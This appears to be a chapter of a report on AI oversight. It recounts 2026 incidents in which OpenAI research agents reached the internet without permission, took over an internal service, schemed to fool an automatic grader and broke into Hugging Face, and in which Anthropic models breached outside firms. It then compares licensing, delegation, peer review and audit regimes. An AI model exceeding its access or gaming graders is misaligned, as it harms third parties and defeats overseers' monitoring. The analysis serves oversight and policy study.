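| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test but let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service | OpenAI's incident leaders, who did not know how significant the agents' messages were |
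| 7 July | OpenAI restarted the tests after making repairs | OpenAI's security and research staff |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in, which it had detected itself | The public, but not that OpenAI was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data | OpenAI still did not know its agents were involved |
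| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the break-in. Nobody connected them, and on 27 June the people who knew about the agents' messages decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Better detection alone might not have helped if the information still had not reached someone prepared to stop the test.

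OpenAI's first public account was more flattering. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, though it acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion on its own systems. The August report showed that OpenAI's decisive alert came six days after the break-in had ended. In the July post, OpenAI also mentioned regular briefings for the board's Safety and Security Committee, but by then the most important decisions had already been made.

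OpenAI could probably have caught the problem earlier with a check it already had. Its automated monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but the company had concentrated them on coding agents used by staff, not on research tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It had improved them with knowledge of the incident before reaching this conclusion, and Fortune (2026) points to research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its real aims. The claim is still believable, because the agents wrote openly about trying to deceive the automatic grader.

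External checks had little chance of preventing the breach. Outside evaluators usually see a particular model when its developer invites them to, and this one was never going to be sold. For the same reason, the EU's duty to report serious incidents did not clearly apply to it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains. An annual audit might have come months too late. An internal auditor could have helped beforehand by checking whether warnings from research teams reached the people responsible for security.

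Afterwards, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and had six days to do it, according to Platformer. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts and spoke to OpenAI's staff. They counted some 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages, and found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

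The reviewers also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. They found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI had asked the reviewers to examine only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period excluded the 27 June decision to continue and OpenAI's response after the break-in, so the reviewers investigated the models much more thoroughly than they investigated the managers.

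By early October OpenAI had fired safety staff involved in its own investigation. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The dispute shows how vulnerable internal investigators are because they work for the company they are investigating, but it does not establish that OpenAI punished anyone for their findings.

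*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the public knows about such failures only because companies choose to disclose them. This is only partly true of OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI system in their evidence. They might well have identified OpenAI without its help.

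Anthropic's incidents are better evidence for Freedman and Hadfield's argument. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Two of the companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). Freedman and Hadfield support a bill in Congress to license outside verifiers, but those verifiers would also need access to records like these to find what Anthropic had missed.

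It is hard to name a specific promise that OpenAI broke in the Hugging Face case, because its framework focused on model releases and the main model involved was not intended for release. A company can follow its published rules fairly well and still have a serious accident if the rules cover the wrong stage of the work.

### OpenAI stops training twice

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before restarting it. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model responsible. It also isolated risky work more strictly, began building tools to halt tests across the company, and set out to centralise its response to incidents.

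In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it looked for stronger evidence that its models behaved as intended. The company said the new security work had been very costly and caused long delays.

OpenAI was concerned about Astra, a model that might have reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. The framework has a rule about halting development at that level, but OpenAI let some of Astra's training and evaluation continue under its strictest security requirements. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on two questions, both of which it answered itself: whether a model that might be Critical counts as Critical, and whether those requirements were the safeguards the framework refers to.

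The second pause came after an agent reached a public chatbot on 20 September during a training run that should have had no live internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run, and on 25 September it announced that it was also pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

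OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet, but monitoring detected it. In the summer, OpenAI had discovered the break-in almost eight weeks after one of its teams first saw unauthorised internet access. The improvement since then is probably the best evidence in the record that a developer can learn from a failure and fix its own controls quickly.

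The pauses are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without outside pressure. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face incident in August. The September pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause also left ChatGPT and the company's other public services running, so it delayed future products without cutting off existing sales.

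In August, Anthropic said it did not need to follow OpenAI's example because its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). 北京商报 reports that by late September, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. In November, it paused general releases, within nine months of dropping its promise to pause.

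OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October. It had said it would resume after confirming the repair and testing the system further, and OpenAI itself decided when it had done enough.

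## Professional licences, delegated approval and industry peer review

A structural engineer who signs the plans for a bridge puts a professional licence at risk, but the OpenAI staff who ended the September pause did not. Other industries also make insiders answer to someone besides their employer. Aircraft manufacturers employ engineers who approve designs on the government's behalf, and nuclear operators let staff from other utilities inspect their plants. These arrangements draw on expertise that governments often lack, and most are old enough to have a track record.

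### How a professional licence works

A self-governing profession starts by controlling who can do the work. To get a professional licence, an American engineer usually needs an accredited degree, about four years of supervised experience and passing scores on two exams. State boards made up largely of engineers apply these requirements. The law reserves certain tasks, such as sealing the plans for a public building, for licence holders, so construction cannot start until a licensed engineer agrees to sign.

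A professional licence brings duties that override the employer's wishes. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put public safety first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Lawyers have duties to the court that limit what they can do for a client, and many US states require doctors to report colleagues whose illness, drinking or drug use makes them unsafe to practise. Some professions also restrict who may own their firms.

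An engineer who fails in these duties can lose the right to practise. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design. The threat of losing a licence can also strengthen the position of an engineer who refuses to seal a dangerous plan, because they can point out that signing would risk their career, and the employer knows that any licensed replacement would run the same risk.

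### Whether doctors report unfit colleagues

Licensing boards rarely watch doctors at work, so they rely on other doctors to identify dangerous colleagues. In *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences*, DesRoches, Rao and colleagues (2010) measured how often doctors do so. In 2009 they sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 3,500 American doctors, 500 from each of seven specialties. Of the 2,938 who were eligible, 1,891 answered.

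Of the doctors surveyed, 64% completely agreed that doctors should report every significantly impaired or incompetent colleague. Within the past three years, 309 doctors (17%) had known of such a colleague in their own hospital, group or practice, and 67% of them said they had reported the most recent case. The figure was 76% in hospitals but only 44% among doctors who worked alone or with one partner, perhaps because they would have had to report a business partner or a nearby doctor who referred patients to them.

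The survey also asked the 309 doctors their reasons for any time they had stayed silent. The most common reason, given by 19%, was that someone else was dealing with the problem. Another 15% thought nothing would happen if they reported it, and 12% feared retribution.

These are the doctors' own accounts, and people tend to exaggerate how well they behave, so the true reporting rate may be lower. But some of those who left the matter to someone else may have been right to do so. Scientific American's *Many physicians fail to report incompetent or incapacitated colleagues* quotes DesRoches saying that the findings "cast serious doubt" on medicine's ability to regulate itself in such cases. According to KFF Health News' *Doctors Reluctant To Report Colleagues For Being Impaired, Incompetent*, DesRoches still considered self-regulation the best alternative but thought it needed strengthening.

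Governments sometimes intervene when a profession regulates itself badly. In England and Wales, the Law Society used to both represent solicitors and handle complaints about them, and it was criticised for years for handling those complaints slowly and badly. The Legal Services Act 2007 moved clients' complaints to an independent ombudsman, which opened in 2010. Solicitors kept their own regulator, but the Act made the professional bodies separate regulation from promoting lawyers' interests and set up a board with a majority of non-lawyers to oversee the profession's regulators.

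Unhappy clients made the Law Society's failures hard to ignore. But if an AI developer tested a model carelessly for biological weapons risks, no clients would be unhappy unless someone used the model in an attack. A profession of AI engineers could therefore neglect its duties for a long time before a government had any reason to step in.

### Boeing employees who approve designs for the regulator

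Before a manufacturer can sell a new aircraft in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify it. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to qualified people outside government, including the manufacturer's own employees. These employees have what might be called credentialed autonomy, the freedom to judge their own company's work because they hold a recognised qualification or appointment.

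The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, but it changed how it does so in 2005. Before then, it appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new programme, Organization Designation Authorization, it authorised companies instead, and an experienced company such as Boeing could choose and manage the delegates itself. The FAA planned to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs and review new or safety-critical ones itself.

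The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the results of this arrangement. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

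In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. These included safety documents on MCAS that the agency had originally kept for itself. Boeing had about 1,500 delegates, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers.

The committee found four cases in which delegates knew something important about the aircraft and did not tell the FAA:

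- In 2013, a delegate approved a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff had worried that calling it a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. Boeing later replied that the team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but the committee pointed out that the same record limited the name to internal use.
- In 2016, a delegate questioned how pilots would cope if MCAS switched on repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that the software violated no requirement.
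- Several delegates knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react faster.
- In 2017, a delegate knew that an alert meant to warn pilots of disagreement between two sensors did not work on most of the new aircraft. Boeing kept delivering them.

Some delegates raised concerns inside Boeing, but colleagues explained them away. No rule specifically required delegates to take their concerns to the FAA, and Boeing's procedures discouraged it. Managers and advisers stood between the delegates and the agency's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the FAA had to answer.

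Boeing also paid and supervised the delegates. In a November 2016 internal survey, 39% of the delegates who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former leaders of the 737 MAX programme told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but a separate review by several countries' aviation authorities also found signs of undue pressure on delegates and doubted that the FAA office had enough engineers. Nobody can know whether the FAA would have acted on the missing information, and its senior managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. Delegation did not always lead to disaster, since US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while the FAA was delegating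 most certification work. The 737 MAX suggests that delegation is most dangerous when a design is new and the regulator relies on the company to explain which parts matter.

### What Congress changed after the crashes

Congress reformed the programme in December 2020. The U.S. Code now requires the FAA to approve each delegate whom an aircraft designer selects from January 2022 onwards. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* lists other measures, including FAA safety advisers who communicate directly with delegates, civil penalties for supervisors who put undue pressure on them, and an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. The reform also made it illegal to interfere with delegates by giving them conflicting duties.

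The independent reviewers reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegates, leaving fewer opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and furloughs. Congress could change who approved the delegates and whom they could talk to, but the delegates still depended on Boeing for their careers.

A frontier developer's biosecurity staff would be in much the same position if a government authorised them to approve the company's biological weapons test. They would need a direct line to officials and a duty to pass on bad results, even when no written requirement had been broken. The government would also need enough specialists to understand their reports. AI regulators would probably struggle with this more than the FAA did, since almost every frontier model is new in ways that matter to safety.

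### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant, compare its work with INPO's standards and grade it. INPO keeps the grades confidential but reveals them to the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it.

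Those colleagues have good reason to care, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. For this reason, the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The operators also compete less than most companies do. For much of INPO's history, regulated utilities sold power in their own territories, so a company did not usually lose customers by helping another run its reactor.

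Two outside bodies also give operators reasons to follow INPO's advice. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO twice gave its own assessment to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown after its own inspection. An operator that ignored INPO's private advice therefore risked more public scrutiny from the regulator.

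Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Government regulation also tightened after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction was due to INPO. INPO's inspections can also miss serious problems. INPO and the government had both been inspecting the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years when workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

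### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

The American chemical industry had a similar reputation problem. A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

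The codes prescribed actions but not results. For example, the pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves every year and sent in the results, signed by the chief executive, but nobody outside the company had to check them. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

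King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. Because a pound of arsenic is worse than a pound of rubbing alcohol, they weighted each chemical by how little of it a company could spill before having to report it. They then estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit, separately for each year and branch of the industry:

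Expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

King and Lenox measured size by number of employees and estimated a, b and c from the data. A facility that emitted more than expected counted as dirty for its kind. They averaged the facility scores within each company and tracked the averages from year to year, so they could compare members with non-members that did similar work.

Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler analyses they improved more slowly. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, a method that relies on the few that joined or left during the study. The data are therefore reasonable evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but only weak evidence that it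 slowed it.

The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by almost half over the period. Its rate of improvement rose after 1990, though the members' rate did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to companies that had stayed out. Other explanations are possible. For example, members may have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study also measured only toxic emissions, so it could have missed progress on accidents or transport.

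King and Lenox think companies joined partly for protection, because membership made it hard for outsiders to tell careless companies from careful ones. They conclude that an industry code may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. Trade associations are badly placed to impose penalties themselves, since competition law often limits how far rivals can punish one another.

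Responsible Care did become stricter. By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with helping the programme improve. King also observes that successful programmes tend to have pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and an impartial way to check compliance.

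### The Frontier Model Forum compared with both

Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes appear in industries the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an association of their own, the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum supports safety research and publishes reports on members' practices, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models.

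The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments gives useful advice on how outsiders could check a developer's test for biological weapons risk. They could repeat the test, examine whether it measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of biology, or try a different method. But the Forum says the report describes current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards". Developers "may" bring in outside assessors at the times and depths they consider most useful, so a member that never invited one would break no rule in the report.

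| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier Model Forum's assessment guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members must meet | Detailed standards for running a plant | Management practices, with no required level of emissions | No set standard |
| Who checks them | INPO staff and people from other operators | Each company assesses itself | The developer, with outside assessors if it chooses |
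| What happens to a poor performer | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums and possible action by the regulator | Offers of help, and expulsion in theory | No penalty |

On this evidence, the Forum has even less power over its members than the chemical association had. Like INPO, however, it has few members, which helps. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists free riding among the main threats to industry self-regulation, and it is harder for a company to free ride unnoticed in a small group.

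Competition makes it harder for AI developers to copy INPO. A nuclear operator can show a visitor from another operator its maintenance records without risking its customers, but a visitor from a rival AI developer might learn how to train a better model. AI developers also have a less clear shared interest in preventing each other's accidents. A serious accident at one could bring strict regulation for all of them, but it could also send that developer's customers to its competitors. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic publicly contrasted its own safeguards with OpenAI's.

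The Forum could still take on some of INPO's functions without its members revealing their training methods. For instance, joint teams could check how companies contain models during tests, or how quickly a warning reaches someone with the authority to stop a test. The companies would have to accept a common standard, and an insurer or regulator would have to act on the results. The White House accord has no such enforcer, so for now it is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO.

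### Whether AI engineers could be licensed

Several people and organisations have proposed turning AI engineering into a profession like medicine. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would develop technical standards and police its own members, which would give engineers more power to resist their companies. BCS, the British professional body for computing, wants people in high-stakes technology jobs, including those in AI, to be registered professionals who meet independent standards.

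In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a large international computing society, opposed licensing software engineers because it thought the idea was premature and would not make software more reliable. American engineering boards still introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013. Only 81 people took it over five sittings, and the boards' national council dropped it in 2019.

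The exam offered little because most software engineers could do their jobs without it. Many American states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products, so even mechanical engineers who design cars often have no licence. AI engineers at a frontier developer would probably fall under the same exemption unless a legislature decided otherwise. A voluntary certificate might show that an engineer had studied AI safety, but it would not let them hold up a project by refusing to sign, as a structural engineer can.

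A more basic objection is that nobody knows what the exam should contain. Structural engineers can calculate the load on a beam with methods that have worked for generations, but AI developers have no equivalent for predicting what a new model will do. An exam could go out of date as quickly as Anthropic's old list of fixed tests. The people best qualified to update it mostly work for a few developers, which could end up writing the rules for their own staff.

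Enough is already known to support a narrower licence, though. Someone who signs off a model's biological weapons test should know how to keep reliable records, tell a real result from chance, and check that the tested model is the one going on sale. They should also report bad results honestly. A board for AI could punish someone for falsifying a test without settling how dangerous the model was, just as a medical board can discipline a doctor for falsifying a patient's notes without having a complete theory of disease.

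Licensing every engineer would also leave each one with little responsibility, since hundreds of people may contribute to a model and few of them see the whole. It could keep talented newcomers out, and a company might move the work to a country without the rule. A law that required a licensed person to sign each major risk assessment would avoid many of these problems. After a serious breach, that person could lose the right to sign for any developer, so the company could not protect them by keeping them on the payroll.

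A signature would only be worth something if the signer could refuse to give it and still find work. A structural engineer who loses one client can usually find another, but a specialist in frontier models has perhaps half a dozen likely employers, all of which might prefer someone more agreeable. Many of Boeing's delegates felt pressure even though they had formal authority.

### Protection for staff who report or refuse

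California and Illinois protect some AI employees who raise concerns, without making them members of a licensed profession. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The employee is protected even if mistaken, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe the information showed such a danger or breach.

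The engrossed bill in the Illinois General Assembly has almost the same clause, but also lets employees report to the state's emergency management agency. Like California, it would require large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. The company would have to update the employee monthly on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, though it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

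Both texts define a covered employee narrowly, as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The biosecurity tester in the running example would qualify. An engineer in product development who saw that someone had altered the test results might not, and would then have to rely on general state whistleblower law.

The two states differ in what an employee can do after being punished. In California, an employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. A successful employee can recover legal fees. The Illinois bill creates no private right to sue and sets no civil penalty for retaliation. An employee there could still have a case under the state's general Whistleblower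 Act, which the bill leaves in place.

Neither clause protects an employee who goes to a newspaper. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to tolerate public criticism when other channels failed. The employees argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because those protections focused on illegal activity, and many of the dangers that worried them were still legal. The new clauses partly address this complaint by letting an employee report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law.

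The AI clauses protect employees who report problems but do not give them a right to refuse work, although both states' general laws protect someone who refuses to take part in breaking the law. California requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so an engineer who refused to skip a promised biological test might have a good case. The case would be much weaker for an engineer who refused to approve a lawful release because the test was too easy. A professional duty to the public would add the most in that second situation, because it would cover dangerous work that no legislature had yet banned.

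In the survey of doctors, more had stayed silent because they expected nothing to happen than because they feared retribution. The monthly updates may therefore do as much as the ban on punishment to encourage people to speak up, provided the company has something to report.

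## How an external audit of a developer works

An external auditor has permission to read a developer's records and question its staff, and looks for problems such as altered test results instead of relying on an employee to notice and report them. AI developers have only recently begun to give outsiders this permission, so the procedure below is still partly a proposal. It comes mainly from Brundage and colleagues, who borrowed much of it from finance, aviation and other industries with a long history of audits.

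### The steps of an audit

The auditor and the company first agree on a scope, which sets out the dangers, models and period the audit will cover. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of danger: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. An audit can cover less than this, but the auditor should report what it left out and why. A narrow scope can hide the most important facts, as when OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine only one week of the Hugging Face incident. Auditors therefore need the freedom to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

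The next step is to set criteria for what counts as enough evidence of safety. These can come from laws, technical standards, good industry practice or the company's own promises. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) starting with the company's safety claims and trying to verify or disprove each one. Ideally, the auditor writes down the questions, measurements and pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. Frontier AI does not yet have a detailed, generally accepted set of criteria.

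The auditor then needs access, which for a biological weapons test means a version of the model without its safeguards, the original test logs and the records of the decision to release. The company may insist that auditors use monitored laptops or work in a secure room. Auditors also need to keep their tests hidden from the company, because a developer that can watch the tests could train its next model to pass them. They can plant distinctive text in their questions to detect later whether a developer has trained a model on them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

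The auditor repeats some of the company's tests and runs some of its own. Few organisations have biologists, security specialists and machine learning researchers all on staff, so a lead auditor may need to hire subcontractors, but it remains responsible for the whole result.

Auditors compare the test results with records and interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors "need access to people, primarily". In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he says that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. For example, if an engineer mentioned in an interview that managers usually approve a release before the biological test results arrive, the auditor would know to compare the two dates in the logs.

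Before finishing, the auditor shows the company draft findings so that it can correct factual errors, such as a mix-up between two versions of a model, or supply missing evidence. The company might also lobby for a kinder conclusion, so Brundage and colleagues want the final record to include the company's objections and the auditor's answers. An arbitrator could settle any remaining dispute without holding up the audit.

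The report gives the scope, the level of confidence, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. It should be detailed enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps. The board, senior executives and in some cases a regulator receive the full text. The public gets a summary or a redacted version, with a statement from the auditor that any summary is fair.

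A finding about an AI system can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If the company changes one of these, the finding lapses or the auditor checks it again. The auditor might review governance once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and use automatic monitoring for settings that change daily. The annual audits that Illinois will require fit the schedule for governance reviews.

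### Why testing a model is not the same as auditing a company

Brundage and colleagues use the term abstraction error for drawing the wrong conclusion about a company from a sound test of one model. Causes include overlooked variants of the model and later changes to the product.

Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A model might refuse a harmful request in a single conversation but carry it out in pieces when other software connects it to tools and gives it a long series of small tasks. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

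A company may also protect its product well but fail to secure the files that contain the model. An evaluator could spend weeks failing to get past a chatbot's filters while a thief copies the model from a poorly guarded research server and runs it without filters.

An auditor of the whole company examines its models, computing hardware and governance. Records of what the company's chips were doing can reveal a large undisclosed training run. If the records have gaps, the company may be hiding something or may not know what its own staff are doing.

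Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that most evaluations happen at the wrong time. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then a company may have used the model internally for months, with access to systems that no customer could reach. Apollo Research has a stake in this argument because it wants to work inside developers. Still, the Hugging Face incident supports the argument, since it mainly involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

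Auditors still need to test models. If they read only meeting minutes and policies, they might confirm that the right committee approved a release without noticing that the committee relied on a useless test.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a finding deserves. The levels don't measure how safe a company is, since an auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company is dangerous. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates.

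| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, including different versions and settings; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company says about itself, including that its documents match its practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of important systems; samples of logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
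| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and unannounced visits | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

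Auditors at the first two levels can find mistakes and careless work, but they would probably miss a determined fraud. The upper levels are meant to catch deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to inspections under arms control treaties, and think the United States and China might one day need something like it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They recommend AAL-1 now for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies.

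In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The biggest obstacle is that the auditor has to establish that nothing is missing. Someone can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and neither act leaves much for an auditor to find. Rewards for whistleblowers might help. Methods that let a company prove which computations produced a model might also help, because the auditor could then look for unaccounted-for computing power.

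The evidence an auditor wants is often the information a company most wants to protect. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it followed an agreed rule when training a model, without showing anyone the model. These proofs still require too much computing power to be practical at scale.

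Even a complete inspection would establish the facts only for the day it was done, so the upper levels also need monitoring that detects important changes immediately. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. They described both dates as uncertain.

### One claim at the first two levels

Suppose a developer says that every model it released last year passed the company's threshold for biological risk. The auditor first has to find out what "passed" means. It could mean that no model crossed the threshold, or that every model that crossed it had the required safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy, for instance, a model can cross the lower biological threshold and still be sold with extra safeguards. The auditor also has to decide whether a special version for one customer counts as a release.

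Having settled this, the auditor might ask for the following evidence.

| What the auditor needs to know | Evidence at AAL-1 | Additional evidence at AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the company released | The company's own list | Release logs and records of computing use, to look for models missing from the list |
| What the threshold was at the time | The framework in force on the release date | Internal records of any changes and the reasons for them |
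| Whether staff ran the test before release | The test report and a signed statement from the manager responsible | Dated test logs, the release checklist and the record of approval |
| Whether they tested the model that went on sale | The company's written assurance | A statistical comparison of the tested model with the public one |
| Whether the test was hard enough | The auditor's own questions, put to the model with its filters off | A repeat of some company tests, longer attacks by specialists, and checks for deliberately low scores |
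| Whether anyone objected | Interviews with the head of biosecurity and the person who approved the release | Records of complaints and incidents, and interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff |

An auditor at AAL-1 studies a single system, so they can't confirm a claim about every release. At most, they could report that they found no sign of a skipped test or a dangerous result for the model they examined. If a manager had signed a false statement about an earlier model, the auditor would be unlikely to find out.

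At AAL-2 the auditor could check several releases, but a random sample can still miss a skipped test. If a company made 20 releases and skipped the test for one of them, an auditor who checked five at random would have only a 25% chance of including that release. The auditor would do better to pick releases that were rushed or had results close to the threshold. The auditor should then say how many releases they checked, and not imply that they verified all 20.

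### The narrower compliance review

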